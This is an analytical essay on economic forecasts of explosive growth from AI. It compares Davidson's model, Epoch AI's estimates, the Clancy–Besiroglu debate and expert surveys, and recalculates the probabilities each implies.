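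Other recent models also differ on whether human labour remains a bottleneck to growth. According to a summary in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which machines eventually perform every task that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that some essential physical tasks can never be automated at any finite cost. It follows almost directly from this assumption that human labour remains a bottleneck even with unlimited computing power, as the paper concludes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead identifies the bottleneck as the cost of having people check what AI produces.

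Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, considers 30% growth "very unlikely". He points out that computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet growth in the wider economy has not accelerated. He also doubts that full automation would be enough. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. If many services are like this, β could be well below 1.

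In his reply, Davidson argued that output could rise enormously without new kinds of transport or infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year do now, world output per person would be about a hundred times higher, and reaching that level in 18 years would require growth of 30% a year. This is a good answer to the claim that people would run out of things to want. It is less convincing for goods that depend on land or location, because AI cannot easily increase their supply.

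The work on weak links should have only a small effect on the 80%, because that figure assumes AI with the same effect on growth as robots that can replace every worker. It casts more doubt on an earlier step, the assumption that robots would arrive soon after a virtual worker. A reader persuaded by Jones and Tonetti should add a separate probability for that step and leave the theory weight roughly where it is, because lowering that weight too would count the same doubt twice.

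### When AI automates research first

AI may take over research well before it can do most other work. If it does, the effect on growth depends on where capital can replace labour, that is, where the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. Davidson's appendix gives conditions for four cases, stated here with his version of φ.

| Where capital can replace labour | Condition for accelerating growth | Result if φ is about −2 |
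|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | φ above 1 | Not met |
| Production only | Doubling capital and labour doubles output | Met on the standard assumption |
| Research only | φ above 0 | Not met |
| Both | r ÷ (1 − r) above 1 − φ, where r is the return to capital and labour together | Met if r is 0.9, since 9 is above 3 |

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of growth models, revised in September 2025. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost every model they consider. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough on its own. This supports Davidson's increase from 80% to 90%, because the result for automating production does not depend on ideas being the source of growth.

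In a newer model, automating research has a larger effect on growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into several sectors whose discoveries help one another, and let higher output fund more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or unlimited growth, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances quickly enough. The result probably differs from the research-only case in the table because software has improved much faster than technology in general, and because the simulation also automates a little work elsewhere.

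This suggests that something less capable than a full virtual worker might be enough. The model gives little reason to raise the weight on idea-based theories, since it assumes that ideas drive growth and Davidson co-authored it. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by two of his co-authors, is less decisive. It puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds concern progress in AI, which could accelerate without raising world output by 30% a year.

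Research has weak links as well. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper in which Benjamin Jones argues that hard-to-improve steps limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole. He had made a similar point in his review of Davidson's report. If an AI's theories could only be tested with a larger particle collider, the tests would have to wait until the collider was built.

Epoch AI's *Growth and AI Transition Endogenous* model, or *GATE* (2025), combines several of these mechanisms in a public online simulator. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The resulting computing power automates more tasks and supplies more digital workers, which produce more output to invest. Users can choose how far AI and human work complement each other, how costly it is to expand production quickly, and whether a fixed input such as land limits growth.

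GATE includes no technological progress outside AI, so it cannot test the broader theory that new ideas drive growth. Any acceleration in growth comes from investment in AI and from automation. By default, a single planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest, which probably makes investment faster than it would be in reality. An optional setting adds uncertainty. The results depend on what users assume about substitution and bottlenecks, so GATE is useful for exploring the consequences of a view, but it is not a reason to raise or lower the 80%.

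### How the theory weights change the forecast

The next table shows the effect of lowering each of the two 80% figures in turn. All the results are recalculations, not figures published by Open Philanthropy. The last two columns use the 95% chance of timely AI suggested by forecasts from late 2026.

| Figure reduced to | Final probability reduced, 2021 timing | Starting weight reduced, 2021 timing | Final probability reduced, 2026 timing | Starting weight reduced, 2026 timing |
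|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 28% | 28% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 18% | 24% | 36% | 48% |
| 20% | 8% | 19% | 14% | 38% |

Someone who keeps Davidson's original timing but thinks there is only a 20% chance that AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth gets a result below his floor of 10%. Merely preferring accumulation models to idea-based ones lowers the result much less, because the formula still gives explosive growth a 50% probability under those models. To reach 8%, a sceptic has to argue that growth models in general will fail once machines can replace people, or that the accumulation models that predict explosive growth are also wrong.

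A higher weight on semi-endogenous theory raises the probability of both explosive growth and a slowdown. The comparison below cuts this weight from 75% to 25%. It assumes that the weight on idea-based theories also falls, from 80% to 30%, and keeps the rest of Davidson's procedure and his 2021 timing.

| Outcome by 2100 | 75% on semi-endogenous theory | 25% on semi-endogenous theory |
|---|---|---|
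| Explosive growth | 28% | 21% |
| Significant increase | 7% | 5% |
| Steady growth | 24% | 56% |
| Slow growth | 40% | 18% |

The probability of steady growth more than doubles, and most of the increase comes from a lower probability of slow growth. A forecaster who expects income per person to keep rising by 2% a year therefore disagrees with Davidson even more about stagnation than about explosive growth.

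Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth without advanced AI at only 2% because he trusts idea-based theories, so a reader who doubts those theories should also raise that estimate. With a 20% chance that AI robots tend to cause explosive growth, raising the 2% to 10% would increase the result from 8% to 12%.

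## Judgements about obstacles, and Epoch AI's estimate of about even odds

Even if AI can replace human workers, a bottleneck that no growth model includes could keep growth below 30%. Davidson's 25% chance of such a bottleneck rests on very little research, though he lists a few candidates and briefly explains why none is likely to be decisive. The figure has become more important since 2021. With his original 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, doubling the chance of a bottleneck to 50% would have lowered the probability of explosive growth from 28% to 19%. With a 95% chance of a virtual worker, in line with forecasts from late 2026, the same change lowers it from 57% to 38%. Open Philanthropy did not publish these recalculations.

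Erdil and Besiroglu examine obstacles in much more detail. They go through nine objections to explosive growth rather than putting weights on growth models. For each objection, they estimate where they can how far it would hold growth back, and rate in words how likely it is to prevent explosive growth. An appendix defines "very unlikely" as 1–10%, "unlikely" as 10–33%, and "about as likely as not" as 33–66%.

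| Objection | Rating | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to last for decades almost everywhere |
| Inputs that investment cannot expand run short | Unlikely | The world uses a small fraction of its land and energy |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely | The last tasks to go add the most to output |
| AI does not reliably do what its users want (the alignment problem) | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
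| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors show no consistent bias |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely | Adding AI workers could be enough without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely | The preference would have to cover too many tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
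| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The limits are many orders of magnitude away |

Erdil and Besiroglu searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments, so the length of the list is not evidence against explosive growth. They say they have become more sympathetic to the idea than economists seem to be.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict AI more easily than if it came from small teams with clever ideas, as researchers once expected. Its performance depends on computation and data, and large data centres are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu think that governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 operations for some time. Governments could also require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret intellectual property law so strictly that developers lose access to data.

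Such limits would get harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Two estimates for computer vision suggest that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 9 months or every 16 months. Over a decade, the requirement would fall about 10,000-fold at the faster rate and 180-fold at the slower one. The human brain shows that human-level performance is possible with no more energy or data than one person uses. If AI became that efficient, enforcing a ban would require surveillance on a scale that no government has attempted.

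The historical evidence is thin. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but both left the country anyway. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu added that six government departments took part but forgot to restrict the tools for making the machines. The example shows that technology is hard to contain, but it is much weaker evidence about whether governments would give up a technology at home, because Britain was using the machines itself and wanted to deny them to rivals.

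Nuclear power is a better example of a country holding back its own technology, but Besiroglu thinks too little was at stake for it to be a guide to AI. Payments for energy make up about 5% of world output, compared with 65–70% for labour. He and Erdil expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

Besiroglu thinks regulation would most likely succeed through an early ban on large training runs, before anyone has shown what the technology could do for growth. In that case, human-level AI would never arrive. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability of its arrival for this reason should not count the ban again when estimating the probability that explosive growth follows.

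### Scarce inputs and the 40% estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu begin with an outside view, an estimate based on how often something has happened before rather than the details of the case. Growth rates have risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, since the agricultural era. During that rise, one important new bottleneck appeared: population stopped growing in step with output. Explosive growth requires growth rates to rise by one more order of magnitude, or tenfold.

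They use a version of Laplace's rule of succession that measures distance continuously instead of counting trials. After one past event, the rule gives:

chance of no new bottleneck = 1 ÷ (1 + distance ahead ÷ distance covered)

The growth rate has already risen by 1.5 orders of magnitude and would have to rise by 1 more, so the formula gives a 60% chance that it does so before a new bottleneck appears and a 40% chance that the bottleneck comes first. The estimate depends on a single event and on where the history begins. In the series that Davidson uses, the growth rate has risen a hundredfold since about 5000 BCE. Replacing 1.5 orders of magnitude with two would lower the chance of a bottleneck to 33%, though neither group published that variant.

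Erdil and Besiroglu then lower the 40% because the most obvious limits, energy and land, leave a lot of room for growth. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. They conclude that these limits would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. That is slightly generous, because a hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is growth of 26% a year. At 30% a year, the same rise would take about 17.5 years.

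Physical capital could also be slow to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and has briefly reached 15%. For explosive growth, the world would need to double China's best rate, though it would have AI to help. In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu pointed out that AI chip production had at least doubled each year for several years, and that Chinese electric car production had grown at a similar pace. But a single industry can draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

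These examples weaken the case for particular bottlenecks more than the outside view, which is mainly about a limit that nobody has thought of. Besiroglu accepts that this objection deserves some credence even when no one can identify the limit. A modest reduction from 40% therefore seems right, and a figure near the top of the 10–33% range is easier to defend than one near the bottom. Davidson's 25% for an unforeseen bottleneck covers much the same possibility and falls within the range.

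### Slow automation and the tasks left to people

The objections about slow automation, alignment and human preferences all depend on how much output can grow while people still do some of the work. If f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the formula in the paper simplifies to:

increase in output = f^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

It assumes that AI supplies unlimited amounts of everything else and workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. The table applies it to three elasticities.

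| Share of tasks AI cannot do | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 5% | 89-fold | 400-fold | 22,000-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of 1/3 pessimistic, because a review of US evidence found values of 0.45 to 0.87. Those values describe substitution between capital and labour across the economy, which may be easier than substitution between individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks, so the first column is not an extreme case.

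Even a huge increase in output is not explosive if it takes long enough. A 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year. Growth could be this slow if automating physical work with robots takes far more computation, data and research than automating office work. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that AI able to do everything would need up to ten orders of magnitude more training computation than AI that first noticeably affects growth. They expect developers to close that gap in 30–40 years at the slowest. A 10,000-fold rise averages 30% a year if it takes about 35 years, which is within that range, so this argument alone does not settle whether growth would be explosive.

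Their second argument is stronger. Suppose that the elasticity is 1/2 and AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year. The formula gives growth of 2% in the first year, 23% when the share left to people falls from 10% to 9%, and 31% when it falls from 8% to 7%. In this calculation, which they did not publish, a steady pace of automation produces explosive growth near the end. A sceptic therefore has to argue that automation will slow down sharply or stop before it reaches the last few tasks, which is plausible if those tasks are last because they are hardest.

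If AI invents facts or pursues the wrong goals, companies may insist on human supervision or human decisions, so alignment problems could leave people in charge of many tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu say that this could plausibly block explosive growth if people kept 25% of tasks and the elasticity was about 1/3. They use the same two values when discussing human preferences, but conclude that output would still rise about tenfold, which is enough for explosive growth if it happens within a decade. The two passages are compatible because an eightfold rise can average 30% a year only if it takes less than about eight years. Such a rise could meet Epoch AI's one-year definition but is too small for the ten-year one in Davidson's appendix.

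In their interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that economists raise bottlenecks without working out what growth rates they would allow. Erdil wanted critics to say which tasks AI cannot do, how badly a shortage of them would hold back the rest, and where the displaced workers would go. Where the workers go can make a large difference. In Jones and Tonetti's example, where displaced workers stay idle, unlimited AI output in a third of the economy raises total output by less than a fifth. With the same elasticity, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an increase of almost 80% if all the displaced resources move to other tasks.

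### The weaker objections

Statistical agencies might fail to record explosive growth, for example because they are slow to include new products. Erdil and Besiroglu think the likely errors are too small to hide it. One estimate is that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. They rate it "unlikely" that measurement errors will keep official growth figures below 30%, and "exceptionally unlikely", or below 1%, that such errors will prevent explosive growth in any sense they care about.

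Even if ideas became much harder to find, cheap AI workers could still raise output quickly, so this obstacle would prevent explosive growth only if other things also went wrong. People also prefer some work to be done by humans. For example, they still watch human chess players although computers play better. But Epoch AI thinks such preferences cover only 5–10% of tasks, and with an elasticity of 0.7, output could still grow several thousandfold.

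The remaining two objections add very little. Electricity and computers did not accelerate growth, which is a reason to start with a low probability that any new technology will, but the authors argue that this history gives no further reason for doubt if every specific objection fails. On physical limits, they estimate that the Earth could support enough computation for 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million times the present population.

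### Multiplying the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu do not combine their ratings into a probability. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be the product of the chances that each one fails. As an illustration, take 20% for each of the five "unlikely" objections and 5% for each of the four "very unlikely" ones:

0.80^5 × 0.95^4 = 27%

At the other extreme, the objections might overlap completely, so that the less likely ones hold only when the more likely ones do. The chance that none holds would then be 80%. The next table repeats both calculations for the ends of the authors' ranges. All the results are recalculations that Epoch AI did not publish.

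| "Unlikely" taken as | "Very unlikely" taken as | None holds, if independent | None holds, with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 57% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 27% | 80% |
| 33% | 10% | 9% | 67% |

The authors expect considerable overlap, mainly because capable AI could help overcome many of the obstacles. If large numbers of AI systems can find a substitute for one scarce material, they can probably find ways around other shortages too. Several objections also hold only if the elasticity of substitution is low, so evidence that it is high would weaken all of them together.

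Suppose the objections share a common cause, AI's ability to solve such problems, and that AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at this. If it is strong, each "unlikely" objection has a 5% chance of holding and each "very unlikely" one has a 1% chance. If it is weak, the chances are 35% and 9%. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the chance that no objection holds is 41%, up from 27% when the objections are independent. If strong AI overcame every obstacle, and the chances for weak AI were 40% and 10%, the result would be 53%. Even odds therefore require either a great deal of overlap between the objections or ratings near the bottom of their ranges. For example, independent objections with chances of 12% and 2% would give about 49%.

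Another drawback of assuming independence is that the answer depends on how finely the authors divide their list. Splitting regulation into separate objections for training and deployment, each with a 20% chance, would lower the product from 27% to 21% without any new evidence.

The final forecast depends heavily on the degree of overlap. If the 27% replaced the 75% chance of no bottleneck in Davidson's tree, the probability of explosive growth would be 11% with his 2021 timing and 20% with a 95% chance of timely AI. Using 80% instead of 27% would give 30% and 61%. The 11% and 20% figures are somewhat too low, because Davidson's separate 80% for growth theory already covers part of the doubt about research and earlier technologies.

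### Two meanings of "about even"

Erdil and Besiroglu use similar words for two different probabilities. In their introduction, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". In their discussion, they call explosive growth "about as likely as not" if AI able to do most or all tasks arrives this century. The first probability equals the second multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives, so both can be exactly 50% only if its arrival is certain.

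The paper calls the arrival of such AI plausible but gives no probability. If the conditional probability is at most 66%, the top of the paper's range, overall odds of 50% require at least a 76% chance of arrival. Epoch AI's own weighted average of timing models gave only a 54% chance of arrival by 2100, and its combination of human forecasts gave 88%. With a conditional probability of 50%, the overall probability would be 27% using the first figure and 44% using the second.

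Besiroglu's personal estimates show how the two figures might fit together. In *The Great Inflection?*, where he and Clancy debated the subject in spring 2023, he gave an 80% chance that such AI would arrive this century and a 65% chance that explosive growth would follow. Multiplying them gives 52%. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the summary that announced the paper, uses both "about even" and "slightly better than even", and 52% fits either description. The sentence about even odds is the same in the summary and in the paper's July 2024 revision, so the revision did not change the headline figure. The summary leaves out the separate conditional estimate, which makes the overall figure easier to misread.

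The same distinction matters when comparing Epoch AI's estimate with Davidson's. Davidson's 30% is an overall probability, and his conditional probability is 60%. A reader who compares the 30% with Epoch AI's conditional "about as likely as not" would wrongly conclude that Davidson is more worried about obstacles. His 60% is near the top of Epoch AI's range, and he defines explosive growth more strictly.

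| Forecaster | Human-level AI arrives | Explosive growth follows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | 45% (by 2080) | 60% | 27% |
| Besiroglu, 2023 debate | 80% (this century) | 65% | 52% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's paper | No figure | 33–66% | "about even" |
| Clancy, 2023 debate | No figure | 10–20% | No figure |

Most of the difference between Davidson and Besiroglu therefore comes from their forecasts of AI. If Davidson had used Besiroglu's 80% for AI arrival and left the rest of his tree unchanged, his result would have been 48%.

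### The debate with Matt Clancy

Clancy, an economist who was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, was much more sceptical than Davidson had been. He and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean that income per person would grow by 20% a year, which would fit about 90 years of progress into ten. He gave this a 10–20% probability given advanced AI, with most of that probability near the lower end of explosive growth rates.

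Clancy's main argument came from the history of automation. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and every task gets 1% harder each year, progress stays steady. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators during the twentieth century, and companies had strong incentives to automate whatever was left, but growth did not accelerate. Clancy concluded that to speed up growth, AI would have to automate work much faster than earlier machines did, or automate all of it.

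Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires faster or complete automation, and expected AI to provide it. Earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, and companies had to reorganise around them. A general AI could take over many tasks at once, and investment can expand its computing power quickly. He thought there would be enough computation to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after there was enough to automate the first 20%.

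Clancy replied that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow it down. Crops take time to grow, and clinical trials have to wait for diseases to progress. An AI may have to learn some trades at the speed of a human apprentice, because no one has recorded the necessary data. Licensing rules protect many professions, and some of the new intelligence would be wasted on contests between advertisers or political parties. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments in parallel, design them better and replace some with simulations. Clancy considered these answers speculative.

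Clancy and Besiroglu also disagreed about how obstacles combine. Clancy did not think any single one would prevent explosive growth. He expected different obstacles to hold back different industries, while industries transformed by AI would produce cheaply and shrink as a share of the economy. Multiplying nine ratings cannot represent this argument, because each rating is the chance that one obstacle is decisive by itself. Several moderate obstacles could hold growth to 15% even if none could do so alone. Full overlap therefore does not guarantee an 80% chance of explosive growth.

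Clancy's argument, however, supports the view that the obstacles are connected. He pointed out that Besiroglu, in his answer on regulation, assumes AI will be powerful enough to overwhelm political resistance. If some other bottleneck made AI less valuable, regulation would be easier to maintain. Sceptics and optimists can accept this connection and still disagree about how powerful AI will be.

Besiroglu ended by recommending a conditional probability between 25% and 75%. The paper sets a slightly lower minimum, calling anything below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks. Clancy's range is at or below that minimum, and in Davidson's tree it would give an overall probability of 6–10% with the 2021 timing or 10–19% with the 2026 timing. The paper's ratings alone do not rule out his view, because if the objections are independent and each has the highest probability in its range,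 there is only a 9% chance that none holds. The 20% minimum rests on the authors' confidence in growth models and in the overlap between obstacles. Clancy rejects their confidence in growth models because he doubts that any economic model can make strong numerical predictions so far outside the conditions it was built to explain.

### What Epoch AI's authors have said since

Besiroglu became more confident after 2023, when he gave explosive growth a 52% chance. In an interview with Hear This Idea, recorded while he was still at Epoch AI, he put the chance at about three quarters if AI can replace most human workers, and his overall probability at roughly the same, "close to an 80% chance". Taken literally, the overall figure is slightly too high, because it could exceed the conditional one only if explosive growth were more likely without such AI than with it. These are rough spoken estimates,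 but the increase since 2023 is large. Most of it comes from his near-certainty that such AI will arrive, not from a new assessment of the obstacles.

In the podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, released on 28 March 2025, Erdil still expected faster growth to be decades away. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth above 5% as 2055–2060. That date is compatible with a high probability of explosive growth by 2100, since it leaves four decades for growth to rise from 5% to 30%.

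Three weeks later, he and Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast. They had by then left to found Mechanize, which gave them a commercial interest in automation. The description of the episode, *AGI is still 30 years away* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), says they are convinced that explosive growth will come, with the economy doubling every year or two (growth of 41–100% a year). They supported this with a rough calculation. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 and performed about as many operations per second as the brain does by some estimates. If it ran software as good as a human mind, it could earn an American wage of $50,000–100,000 a year and pay for itself within about a year. The calculation assumes that wages would hold up as the number of AI workers grew, and it leaves out the cost of robots.

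In the same interview with Patel, Erdil named regulation as the main obstacle but expected it to vary between countries. He thought the United States could achieve explosive growth even if no other country adopted AI. Besiroglu accepted that other countries might embargo a fast-growing rival, though he thought the rival's success would also encourage them to copy its policies.

If countries make different choices, regulation would have to succeed in every large economy to prevent explosive growth permanently. Regulation in only some of them could still delay explosive growth worldwide. If one country produced a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, that country would have to grow by about 110% in a year to raise world growth to 30%. If it grew by 50% a year instead, world growth would reach 30% in the fifth year, by which time the country would produce about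 60% of world output.

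## The weight given to growth continuing as usual

Most long-range economic forecasts extend the past century's growth without addressing the debate about obstacles. These status-quo methods imply a near-zero probability of explosive growth, which a forecaster who trusts them can average with the result of Davidson's tree. The weight these methods deserve depends on whether the low probability comes from evidence or from how economists build the forecasts.

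### Three ways to project growth to 2100

Davidson found three methods in a brief review of the literature. The first is statistical. Economists take growth in income per person since about 1900, filter out booms and recessions, and project the slow-moving part forward. In its simplest form, the model is:

g_t = μ + u_t

Here g_t is growth in year t, μ is a constant long-run average, and u_t is a deviation that averages zero over time. One bad decade can follow another, but growth eventually returns to μ. In the two models of this kind that Davidson studied, average growth to 2100 is about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations above the mean.

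Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, calculate ranges for average US growth over the next 10 to 75 years using a more flexible method, which allows growth to stay above or below its usual level for long periods. But they assume that growth is stationary, which rules out a growth rate that keeps rising as the economy gets larger.

The simple model assumes that growth varies randomly around an average, which largely rules out explosive growth in advance. If growth had been 0.03%, then 0.3%, then 3% over three equally long periods, the model would treat the differences as noise around an average of about 1.1% and forecast a return towards it. Davidson suggests adding a parameter that lets growth accelerate, as Roodman's model does. He suspects that such a model, fitted to data since 1900, would still give explosive growth a low probability, though higher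 than existing models do.

Some forecasters also impose limits that exclude extreme growth paths. The projections in *The Social Cost of Carbon* limit the growth rate of income per person in each country, based on historical growth rates and a survey of experts, whose answers ranged from −0.88% to 5.1% a year. Any value beyond a limit is reset to the limit, which changes fewer than 1% of the simulated values at each end. This has little effect on estimates of typical growth, but it removes any explosive growth from the projections.

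The second method uses a growth model with technology fixed from outside:

Y = A·K^α·L^β

Output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. The forecaster assumes that technology will improve at its average rate since 1900 and takes the size of the future workforce from United Nations projections. Each year a fixed share of output becomes new capital, some old capital wears out, and the formula gives the next year's output. Investment alone cannot sustain growth, so in the long run income per person grows only as fast as technology allows.

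The following example, which is not from Davidson, shows how much depends on that one assumption. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.6, technology that improves by 1.2% a year produces income growth of 2%. Income growth of 30% would require technology to improve by about 17% a year, and no forecaster would choose that figure based on twentieth-century data. More elaborate versions add energy, education or catch-up growth in poorer countries. One lets university education speed up technological progress, but it produces only moderate increases. Davidson's impression is that economists respect these models most. The models typically forecast growth of 1–3% per person, and they represent uncertainty with different scenarios instead of probabilities.

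The third method is to ask experts. They can draw on the other two methods and also allow for a break in the trend, which makes their answers more informative about explosive growth.

### The survey by Christensen and colleagues

Davidson represents the status-quo view with a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018. A panel of peers nominated economists who had contributed to research on growth, knew the evidence on medium- and long-run growth, and specialised in different regions. The researchers selected those with the most nominations. Each economist gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for the average annual growth of world output per person to 2100.

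The researchers averaged the answers for each percentile, leaving out the most extreme ones, and fitted a normal curve to the results. The curve has a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. The experts' combined 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.60% and 3.47%. Davidson writes in his appendix that no individual expert's 90th percentile was above 6%, but in his main text he gives the limit as 5%.

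Early results suggest that 6% is the right figure. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) reports a curve for each of the first eleven experts. The most optimistic has a mean of 4.3% and a 90th percentile of about 5.8%. The most pessimistic has a mean of 0.6%. A third expert was so confident that the fitted curve gives an 80% chance that growth will average between 2.1% and 2.6% over ninety years.

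### Why a normal curve makes explosive growth look impossible

The tails of a normal curve shrink very quickly. With the published mean and standard deviation, growth has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding 5.4% and about a one in 3.5 million chance of exceeding 7.7%. A rate of 30% is 25 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability is effectively zero.

The survey did not cover anything beyond the 90th percentile, so these probabilities come from the curve the researchers chose, not directly from the experts. An expert who privately gave explosive growth a 9% chance could have submitted the same five numbers. Davidson thinks this is unlikely in practice, and a normal curve does fit the answers well between the 10th and 90th percentiles. But a good fit in that range is very weak evidence about the shape of the far tail.

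The survey also asked about average growth from 2010 to 2100, but explosive growth may last only a decade. If income per person grew by 30% a year for ten years and by 2% a year for the other eighty, the average would be 4.8% a year. That is 2.4 standard deviations above the survey's mean, and under the fitted curve, the probability of an average at least that high is about 0.7%. If the 30% growth began in 2095, the average to 2100 would be 3.4%, which is below the experts' combined 90th percentile. Neither Davidson nor Christensen and colleagues published these recalculations.

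The 0.7% includes cases where steady growth of about 5% produces the same average, so explosive growth that ran its full ten years before 2100 would account for only part of it. The survey therefore still implies a probability below 1% for that case, but the figure of 25 standard deviations greatly exaggerates the experts' confidence because it treats 30% as a rate that would have to last for the rest of the century.

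Averaging the experts' percentiles makes the tail even thinner. The combined curve from the first eleven experts gives a 1.5% chance that growth averages at least 4.8%. Averaging the probabilities from their separate curves gives about 6%, half of which comes from the most optimistic expert. Averaging percentiles describes a typical expert. Averaging probabilities is better for forecasting extreme outcomes because it allows for the possibility that an unusual expert is right.

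### How far to trust status-quo forecasts

Davidson gives several reasons to discount the survey. The researchers showed the experts growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent US growth, but showed them nothing about AI or the acceleration of growth over a much longer period, and did not ask directly about extreme outcomes. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it. The researchers warned them about overconfidence and gave them three practice questions, but Davidson notes that people's ranges usually remain too narrow even after such warnings.

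The three methods may also provide less evidence than they appear to. If the experts based their answers on statistical projections and standard growth models, the survey repeats the assumptions of those methods. Davidson still considers the survey the most compelling evidence against explosive growth among these forecasts, because the experts could have predicted a break in the trend and did not.

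The main argument for giving more weight to forecasts that growth will continue as usual is that the leading economies have grown steadily for 150 years. US growth has even slowed since 2000. If an acceleration were close, a large part of the economy should already be growing very quickly, as British manufacturing was before the industrial revolution showed up in national output.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in US data up to about 2014. He argued that if information technology were about to cause explosive growth, signs of it should already be visible in productivity, wages, and the price and quantity of capital. Five of his seven tests suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that a simple extrapolation reached explosive growth only around 2100.

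By May 2026, more recent data had not changed the picture much, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) judged that the sceptics were ahead. In most US sectors, fewer than 10% of firms were using AI. Wage gaps between occupations were not closing, and patents per researcher showed no clear upturn. The commentary adds that people who predict explosive growth are not predicting it for 2026, so its absence so far does little to refute them.

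This evidence is much stronger for the next ten or twenty years than for the end of the century. Nordhaus's results made Davidson less confident of explosive growth by 2040, but hardly changed his view of 2050–2100. A long run of steady growth can also end. The version of Laplace's rule that Erdil and Besiroglu apply to bottlenecks can be applied to the length of this run instead. After 150 years, the chance that it lasts another 74, until 2100, is:

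1 ÷ (1 + 74/150) = 67%

That leaves a one-third chance that the pattern ends, and it could end in a slowdown as easily as in an acceleration. The rule is crude, but it shows that the record alone cannot justify a probability close to zero. Davidson similarly points out that world growth rates of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were both outside the range anyone had seen, so a forecaster who ruled out unprecedented rates would have been wrong both times.

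### How much outside weight changes the result

Suppose a forecaster puts weight w on a status-quo forecast that gives explosive growth no chance, and the rest on a forecast that gives it probability P. The combined probability is (1 − w) × P. For this to fall below a target T, w must be greater than 1 − T/P. The table applies this formula to Davidson's 28% and to the 57% that his tree gives with late-2026 AI forecasts. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Davidson published these recalculations.

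| To bring the probability below | Weight needed against 28% | Weight needed against 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 82% |
| 5% | 82% | 91% |
| 1% | 96% | 98% |

Weighting the tree and the status-quo forecast equally gives probabilities of 14% and 29%. A forecaster can therefore give substantial weight to ordinary growth and still end up above 10%. To reach 1%, the forecaster must be almost certain that the status-quo methods are right and Davidson's reasoning is worthless.

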